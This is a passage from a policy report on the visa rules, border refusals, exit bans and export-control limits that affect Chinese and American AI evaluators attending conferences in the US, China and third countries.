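Chinese researchers who come to the US to study face different visa rules from those who come for a week, though reports on visa restrictions often confuse the two. *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers on F (student) or J (exchange) visas. It covers people who have worked, studied or done research at an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", or who receive funding from such an institution. The proclamation defines this strategy as acquiring foreign technologies and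 diverting them to strengthen China's military.

The proclamation names no institutions and leaves the secretary of state to identify the people it covers. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields that the government decides would not contribute to the strategy. It stays in effect until a president terminates it. The University of Massachusetts (2020) was still updating its guidance in August 2024, and the proclamation appears to remain in force in late 2026.

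In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the US government would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students with links to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. He also promised closer scrutiny of all future visa applications from China, including, in principle, those from visitors. Trump said in June that Chinese students would remain welcome as part of a trade deal, so the announcement does not reliably show how visa officers treat applicants now.

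In the most recent change, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule in July 2026 that replaces open-ended stays for students and exchange visitors with fixed periods of up to four years, according to The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026). The rule applies to all nationalities, but it gives Chinese journalists shorter stays than other journalists.

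| Measure | Visas covered | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a conference visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | F and J, above undergraduate level | No end date | None directly |
| Rubio's announcement (2025) | Mainly student visas | Softened by Trump within weeks | Possibly closer scrutiny |
| Fixed-stay rule (2026) | F, J and journalists' visas | Due to start on 15 September | None directly |

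The type of visa can therefore matter even when the research is the same. Suppose a researcher at a Chinese university with military links wants to spend a year at Berkeley building cyber tests. The proclamation may bar him from getting an exchange visa. To present the same tests in Atlanta for one day, he would apply for a B-1 visa, which the proclamation doesn't cover. The consular officer can still send his file for a security review, and his background may well be a reason to do so.

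### Refusals at the border

A visa lets the holder travel to a US airport and ask an immigration inspector for permission to enter (State Department, 2015), but it doesn't guarantee entry. NeurIPS warns attendees that they may face additional screening at the airport and advises them to bring the same evidence they showed at their visa interview.

In April 2026, China's foreign ministry said that US border officers in Seattle had turned away about 20 Chinese scholars with valid visas. Associated Press' *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (2026) says they were going to an academic conference. The ministry advised people to avoid the airport and accused the officers of "unreasonable questioning", as quoted in CNA's *China tells travellers to use caution after 'malicious' US border checks*.

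US Customs and Border Protection had not answered reporters' questions when these articles appeared, so they give only the Chinese side. KIRO 7's *China tells citizens not to enter U.S. through Sea-Tac Airport* (2026) reports that the airport's owner said it has no control over entry, which is entirely up to the border agency. The reports don't name the conference or the scholars' fields.

In November, the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles also complained that officers at Honolulu's airport had searched travellers' electronic devices, revoked their visas and deported them, according to Global Times' *Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks* (2026). The consulate didn't say how many travellers were affected or whether any were researchers. Such searches would still matter to evaluators, who might have trouble explaining unpublished attack prompts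 on their laptops to a border officer.

### What the numbers cover

It is hard to tell how many Chinese AI researchers miss conferences because of visas. The State Department says it approves the vast majority of visa applications, but this covers all nationalities and kinds of visa. *Common U.S. visa denial reasons and how to avoid them*, an article by the immigration company Marble, counts 2,231,447 refusals in 2023 for failing to show an intention to leave the United States. Applicants overcame only about half a percent of these refusals, or roughly 11,000. These figures also cover all applicants, not just Chinese researchers.

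The State Department also publishes refusal rates for visitor visas by nationality. The Chinese rate would be only a rough guide for researchers, because it also covers tourists and people visiting family. It leaves out people who never applied, people whose visas came too late, and people like the scholars in Seattle, who got their visas without trouble.

A conference could collect better figures on visa outcomes. NeurIPS already asks people who need a US visa to enter their passport country and visa application number on its website. If it also asked what happened to the application, it could publish how many people from each country got a visa in time. When NeurIPS announced its second site in 2025, it mentioned visa difficulties that "some attendees" had experienced but did not say how many people were affected or where they came from.

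Visa refusals also affect conferences held outside the United States. Canada refused visas to a number of African AI researchers when NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018 and Vancouver in 2019. These cases are weak evidence about Chinese applicants, but they show that moving a conference out of the United States can shift refusals to a different group.

None of the people in these cases is known to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators face the same forms and interviews as other computer scientists, perhaps with a greater chance of a security review. But there is no firm evidence that US officials treat them differently.

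### Why researchers already in America may not leave

Chinese researchers already in the United States often run into visa problems when they travel abroad. A visa lets its holder seek entry, but permission to stay is separate, so a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley can legally stay and study after her visa expires. If she goes to Sydney for NeurIPS, however, she usually needs a new student visa to return, which means another interview and possibly another security review. If the review takes 90 days, she will miss much of the spring term, and her experiments may stop while she is away.

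Proclamation 10043 adds a further risk because it restricts entry. A student it covers who travels from California to Australia could be unable to return. Binghamton University tells its students that the proclamation doesn't affect the status of people already in the country. But the proclamation also directs the secretary of state to consider revoking the visas of covered people who are in the United States, so staying there reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

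Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education* explains that under the 2026 rule, students who re-enter the United States must make sure their fixed period of stay hasn't run out, in addition to having a valid visa and school documents. Chen (2026) reported greater concern among Chinese citizens studying in the United States before the rule had taken effect, in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*.

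Many AI researchers in the US could have reason to worry about visas. A Paulson Institute study found that 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, KrASIA reported. The share who need a visa to return to the US is probably lower, because many have since become permanent residents or citizens.

Fear can also spread from quite different cases. In November 2026, immigration officers detained Eva Yi Xie, a Chinese neuroscience student at Princeton, as she tried to fly home from a conference in Washington. Tang (2026) reports in *Chinese neuroscientist at Princeton is held by ICE after detention* that DHS says she overstayed a temporary visa from 2016. Her lawyer says she came to the US with her family at 14 and may live and study there while her asylum application is pending.

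Xie hadn't left the United States, so she was not refused re-entry. Most Chinese doctoral students came on student visas, and their legal position differs from hers. Still, someone deciding whether to fly to Atlanta may remember only that officers detained a Chinese researcher on her way back from a conference.

### Second cities, video and stand-ins

In July 2025, NeurIPS (2025) announced a second site in Mexico City for its December conference, in addition to the main site in San Diego. It cited rapidly growing attendance and the difficulty some people had getting visas when there was only one location. Researchers with accepted papers who couldn't travel to San Diego had priority for about 500 places.

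According to NeurIPS, its Mexico City site had eight workshops, eight tutorials and about 240 posters, along with live streams from the main programme. The posters were equivalent to about 4.5% of the main-track papers accepted that year. Authors who would otherwise have stayed at home could present their work in person, but they couldn't question American evaluators who had gone to San Diego face to face.

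The second site, in Mexico, also did little for Chinese students in the United States who feared they couldn't return if they left. People coming from China still had to get into Mexico, and NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2025* directed attendees to separate Mexican visa requirements.

The arrangement for 2026 is better for people coming from China because the main site is now outside the United States. NeurIPS (2026) says its main aim in allocating places across the three cities is fair access for participants worldwide. It advises people going to Sydney to apply for a visa six to eight weeks before they travel. Someone who wants to arrive on 10 December would therefore apply between 15 and 29 October, over a month after the deadline for an Atlanta applicant who faces a 90-day review. However, following this advice does not guarantee that Australia will decide in time.

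Applicants for Australian visas should also include evidence that they have travelled abroad and attended similar events. A first-year doctoral student may have done neither, and should probably start with a conference that is easier to reach, such as one in Singapore.

Remote attendance on a virtual pass helps with the talks and is the only remedy that requires no travel. A viewer in Beijing could comfortably follow a conference in Sydney, where a 10 a.m. talk starts at 7 a.m. Beijing time. The same talk in Atlanta would start at 11 p.m. Beijing time, and the rest of the day's programme would run through the night. Remote viewers also miss the conversations at the posters and over lunch.

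Invited workshop speakers may not have this option. It is unclear whether a visa refusal counts as an unforeseen emergency under the NeurIPS rule on remote talks, because organisers who invite a speaker from China know that a refusal is possible.

A stand-in presenter helps the paper more than the absent author. If a co-author at Berkeley presents the poster, visitors can learn how the test works and suggest improvements. But the co-author may not know why the team in Hangzhou dropped three tasks, and visitors will remember the co-author rather than the researcher who couldn't come. If no one on the team can travel, they would have to ask a friend, who will know even less about the work.

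For two laboratories that want to repeat each other's tests, a long video call with the logs open would probably be more useful than a rushed conversation at a poster, and it requires no visa. But they first have to find each other and trust each other enough to show the logs, which the conference was supposed to help with. Organizers who set up a second site, or researchers who send a stand-in presenter, could sensibly use them to arrange such calls as well as to present the work.

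### Security reasons and the scientists' reply

The US government justifies its visa restrictions mainly as a way to prevent technology theft. The 2020 proclamation states that Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". On this view, people with ties to China's military are at high risk of being pressured or recruited, whatever their own intentions. The White House said at the time that Chinese theft threatened American safety and security as well as the economy.

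DHS gave a different reason for the 2026 rule, an administrative one that was not specific to Chinese students. It said that the growing number of students and other visitors made them harder to monitor, and cited more than 1.8 million student visa admissions in 2024, over 11% more than the year before.

American scientists reply that restrictions on work with China also hurt the United States. In August 2026, they warned that a White House plan to sharply limit federally funded research with China could damage American competitiveness, according to Xinhua's *Scientists say U.S. will suffer if White House bars research with China* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in promoting this argument, but it was relaying a Washington Post report. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that American and Chinese researchers enrich each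 other's work and that ending their exchange of ideas would be "a massive loss".

A computer science professor at an American public university told the same magazine that he now finds it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. He blames the chilling effect of tensions between the two countries. If he is right, the loss of these students will have a longer-lasting effect than a missed conference, because former students are often the ones who can introduce an American laboratory to a Chinese one.

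The security argument for refusing a visa is much stronger for a year in an American laboratory than for a day at a workshop. A visiting researcher may see unpublished code and learn how a team works, while a workshop speaker mostly presents results that anyone can read. People also trade unpublished details at conferences, and a few minutes' talk about how to get around a model's safeguards could be valuable. But that requires an American who is willing to share the details, and who could also do so by email.

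It is reasonable to screen everyone who works on cyberattacks or dangerous biology, but the long, unpredictable wait is harder to justify. If an agency clears a student in January for a workshop that took place in December, it has kept out someone it found to be no threat. With a deadline for conference cases, or a decision before the student has to buy her ticket, the agency could still refuse anyone it considered dangerous.

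## Limits on travel to China and out of China

A Chinese researcher who has a US visa may still need the Chinese government's permission to leave the country. Holding the meeting in China avoids that problem, but American researchers then have to travel there, and the US government warns that China may stop them from leaving.

### The American advisory

The U.S. State Department's *China* (2026), a travel advisory dated 4 September, puts the mainland at Level 2 of four, "exercise increased caution". Its reasons are arbitrary enforcement of local laws, the risk of unjust detention, and exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country even if they have not been detained.

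According to the advisory, China has used exit bans to make people cooperate with investigations, to settle civil disputes, to press relatives abroad to return, and to gain leverage over foreign governments. Travellers may find out about a ban only when they try to leave, and may have no way to contest it in court.

The State Department's warnings about research matter more to someone who tests models. Chinese officials can treat a wide range of documents and data as state secrets, even retroactively, and the department says the security services have detained Americans for academic research and for reading publicly available material. Collecting examples of how Chinese models fail is ordinary scientific work, but an American doing it in Beijing couldn't be sure that security officers would see it that way.

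The risk also depends on who is travelling. The advisory lists US citizens of Chinese heritage, people with current or former connections to the US government, and anyone on a US government-funded trip. An engineer from CAISI has a government connection and must also follow the agency's travel policy, while a Berkeley professor travelling on private money may fall into none of these groups.

Many people who work on AI in the United States grew up in China. Those who have become US citizens may face extra scrutiny, and China may not recognise their US citizenship if they enter on Chinese documents. Those who are still Chinese citizens can't count on help from an American consul, and China's exit rules apply to them when they visit. These people take the greatest risk by attending, though they could probably explain each side's tests to the other better than anyone.

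### Two detained scholars

Washington officially considers two Americans wrongfully detained in China, and both are scholars. One of them, Min Zin, runs a think tank on Myanmar and is a doctoral candidate at Berkeley. A Chinese professor had invited him to a three-day workshop on economic cooperation, according to NDTV's *US Scholar Went To China For A Workshop. Then He Stopped Responding*. He flew to Kunming on 3 June 2026 but never reached his hotel.

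Nine days later, China's foreign ministry said it suspected Min Zin of espionage, NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026) reports. In early December the authorities moved him to a criminal detention centre, which suggests they intend to prosecute him, according to The Standard's *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention facility* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the country's judicial authorities follow the law and that "there is no such thing as so-called wrongful detention".

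US officials suspect that his student activism in Myanmar and his US-funded research drew the security services' attention, so his case is a poor guide to the danger for someone who writes cyber benchmarks. But it weakens two common reasons for feeling safe, an invitation from a Chinese academic and an earlier trip without trouble, because he had both. In October 2025 he had attended a conference that the Chinese government supported.

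The other detainee, Youlin Chen, did work closer to AI evaluation. He is a Beijing-born seismologist with expertise in detecting North Korean nuclear tests, and China has held him since November 2024. The news reports don't explain what China thinks he did, so his expertise may not be the reason. Still, an evaluator who checks other countries' claims about their AI systems might reasonably see a resemblance to their own work.

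### Invitations and laptops

The State Department advises Americans to enter China on a US passport with a valid Chinese visa. Conference visitors usually support their visa applications with an invitation letter. Under a regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, whoever issues such a letter is responsible for its truth and must help officials check it, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). A foreigner who makes a false statement can be banned from entering China for one to five years.

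An American who says she is visiting China as a tourist and then chairs a private session on cyber tests gives officials a reason to bar her. It is safer to get a letter that describes the actual meeting, though this may be uncomfortable for the organisers of a closed-door session, who would have to tell the authorities what the session is about.

Officials checking why someone is travelling may also ask for "electronic data". Universities often lend staff laptops with no stored email or research files for trips to China. This protects unpublished prompts and test results, but visitors can't open the logs when a Chinese colleague asks why a run failed.

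### What American employers allow

US employers have different rules on travel to China. Staff at the national laboratories generally need the Energy Department's approval for official foreign travel, and CAISI's staff are subject to Commerce Department policies. Universities mostly leave the decision to the researcher, but some state governments are stricter. In November 2024, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies and public universities to stop work trips to China, which would prevent their researchers from accepting invitations to conferences there.

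It is unclear what travel rules the large AI developers set for their employees. Few of those employees appear on WAIC's programmes, which could reflect a ban, a lawyer's advice or a lack of interest. A company could relax a ban for one technical meeting, but engineers who see no point in going would need a better programme.

### When a conversation is an export

The US export rules that limit what Americans can give BAAI also apply to conversations. They cover "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sharing it by file, on a screen or aloud can be an export. Even in the United States, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen visiting Atlanta can count as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

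Whether the speaker needs a licence depends on the subject and the listener. The speaker is unlikely to need one to give most Chinese colleagues general advice on scoring a benchmark. The rules are tighter for technology used to develop intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. They are also tighter if the listener works for BAAI or another organisation on the Entity List.

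Suppose an evaluator has built a tool that writes working exploits, and has told nobody outside her team how it works. If she explains to an engineer over dinner in Shanghai how the tool gets past a common defence, she may break the law, even if she hands nothing over. The exemption for published information would generally cover the conversation if she had already put the same explanation on a public website. But she couldn't responsibly publish it, and meeting in private doesn't solve the legal problem.

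Chinese engineers at these meetings face a similar problem. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, advise Chinese companies to ask whether oral communications, cloud storage, remote access or portable devices could transfer controlled technology across the border. Penalties for breaking China's export rules can now include a ban on leaving the country.

### The China Initiative's long shadow

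The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. According to The Wire China, it ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. In one of the best-known cases, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, over undisclosed ties to China and dropped the charges a year later.

*Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 paper by Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. In it, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65% were worried about collaborating with China. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, around the time the Justice Department's China Initiative ended, so the figures can't show how people feel now. Scientists with strong feelings may also have been more likely to reply.

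The more recent evidence is thinner. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China in 2026 that he is very careful with Chinese counterparts, even though all his research is public. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said. Mengye Ren similarly said that colleagues worry about giving talks at Chinese universities, but these two professors' accounts may not be representative. If they are, fear probably stops more academics from travelling than any formal rule does, since it also deters people who would have got permission if they had asked.

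### Chinese advice, employers' rules and law

Reports that Chinese researchers "can't travel" cover at least three situations. The government may advise someone not to go, an employer may hold a passport or require approval, or the authorities may issue an exit ban that border officers enforce. The evidence for each varies.

In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The advice was not an outright ban, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reported reasons.

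Chinese state companies are known to hold the passports of senior executives. The evidence that private AI companies do this is much weaker. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Other outlets repeated this report, but their coverage is not independent evidence.

China tightened its travel restrictions in 2026. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report from May, says that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their trips but did not always need permission. The authorities choose people for their importance to the country and not only for their rank or employer, so the rules could cover a junior engineer with rare skills.

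By September the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed people. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to requests for comment on either.

Meta bought Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore, for US$2 billion. Chinese authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the sale, the Financial Times reported. Beijing later ordered Meta to unwind the deal. The case shows that the authorities can keep an AI founder from leaving the country, but their aim was to block a sale rather than to stop a researcher from giving a talk.

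| Measure | Kind | Whom it reaches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States, 2025 | Informal advice | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press report from unnamed sources |
| Holding passports | Employer practice | Senior staff of state firms, reportedly some at DeepSeek | Well known for state firms, one report for DeepSeek |
| Exit bans in the Manus case, 2026 | Official order in one case | Two co-founders | Press report |
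| Approval for foreign trips, 2026 | Unpublished official requirement | Selected people at private AI firms, some families | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| State Council regulation, September 2026 | Published law | Chinese citizens who break export or technology rules, among others | Official text |

### What the September regulation adds

The regulation is the only measure in the table whose wording is public. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed term, unlike two other kinds in the same article, which last between six months and three years.

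Lawyers disagree about how broadly Article 4 applies. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export-control information, links it to the Manus case and reads it as a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of specific export rules. Song and Guan say that a ban requires a violation and that nobody may lose the right to leave solely because of their job or employer.

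The text supports Song and Guan, because it requires both a breach and a possible danger. However, it also refers to unnamed "other regulations", which gives officials some discretion. Article 6 normally requires officials to tell the person in writing why they have imposed a ban and how to challenge it, but exempts them if doing so could affect national security. An AI engineer might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, as Americans sometimes do.

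In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that outsiders will only know how China applies its wide powers once there are cases. For now, the regulation doesn't explain the approval lists. Song and Guan say it creates no completely new system of exit approval, so the reported requirement presumably comes from separate, unpublished government instructions.

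The official reasons for the regulation are broad. *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (Xinhua, 2026) lists orderly administration, travellers' lawful rights, and national sovereignty, security and development interests. *New rules to cut overseas travel risks* (Yang, 2026) cites an official statement that new challenges have emerged as the country opens up. Much of the regulation concerns ordinary matters such as visa agents and safety warnings for tourists. Preventing technology leaks is a more convincing reason for Article 4, and Bloomberg's sources also gave it as a main aim of the approval lists.

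### Do the restrictions reach people who test models?

No published rule mentions safety evaluators. Whether one needs permission depends on the employer and on what else the person knows.

A tester at CAICT, a state think tank, probably needs the institution's approval for foreign trips. Song and Guan distinguish such internal approval from a legal exit ban. Someone who travels without approval may get into trouble at work, but border officers will stop them only if a government authority has issued a ban. University researchers may also need approval, since China has restricted the travel of prominent academics for years.

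Shanghai AI Laboratory is harder to classify because it both develops frontier models and evaluates them, as Paul Triolo points out in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. He argues that building models gives its staff expertise that outside testers can't easily get. That expertise could also make the authorities see them as strategically important. Staff who know how the laboratory trains its models have far more to leak than those who only write questions for a public benchmark. They would also be more useful at a technical meeting abroad, but they are more likely to need permission to go.

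Company safety teams have the same difficulty. An Alibaba researcher who tests whether a model follows its behaviour guidelines may also know about unreleased models and how they were trained. An official deciding whether to approve her trip would have to consider what she might say in informal conversation as well as in her presentation.

### Speakers who came, and those who may not have

There is no well-documented case of a safety forum losing a speaker because of these restrictions, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Organisers rarely announce that someone declined, and a researcher who failed to get approval has good reason to cite a scheduling conflict instead.

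Cases of people who did travel are easier to find. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both at Tsinghua, went to the scientists' dialogue in London in April 2026. In July, about two months after Bloomberg reported the approval requirement, Jiayu Shen of Alibaba spoke at the alignment workshop in Seoul, as did researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua. Shen may have had permission, may not have needed it or may work outside mainland China, but the restrictions did not stop every safety researcher at a Chinese AI company from speaking abroad.

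The reported travel restrictions may explain DeepSeek's absence from the Singapore exchange in May, but the company may also avoid such events by choice. It had already stayed out of the second round of China's own voluntary safety commitments, which required no travel abroad.

Americans also kept going to China. Whitfield Diffie gave his keynote at BAAI's conference on 12 June, the day the foreign ministry confirmed Min Zin's arrest. He was presumably in Beijing already, so his appearance is weak evidence of whether the news would have deterred him. Triolo's trip is better evidence, since he spoke on a panel at WAIC about five weeks later, where he argued for independent outside evaluators. But neither man works for the US government or a large AI developer, so their willingness to go is a poor guide to what an engineer from CAISI or OpenAI would do.

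All these trips took place before the September regulation came into force. The NeurIPS workshops in Sydney will be an early test of its effects, but CAST has also withdrawn its travel funding and some Chinese researchers are boycotting the conference, so a Chinese researcher's absence won't necessarily be due to the regulation.

Holding meetings in a third country may also help less than it did. The 2025 advice concerned trips to the United States, so it did not apply to a meeting in Singapore or Seoul. The approval requirement reported in 2026 covers all foreign travel, so a researcher on the list needs permission to go to Singapore as well as Atlanta, though officials may be more willing to grant it for Singapore.
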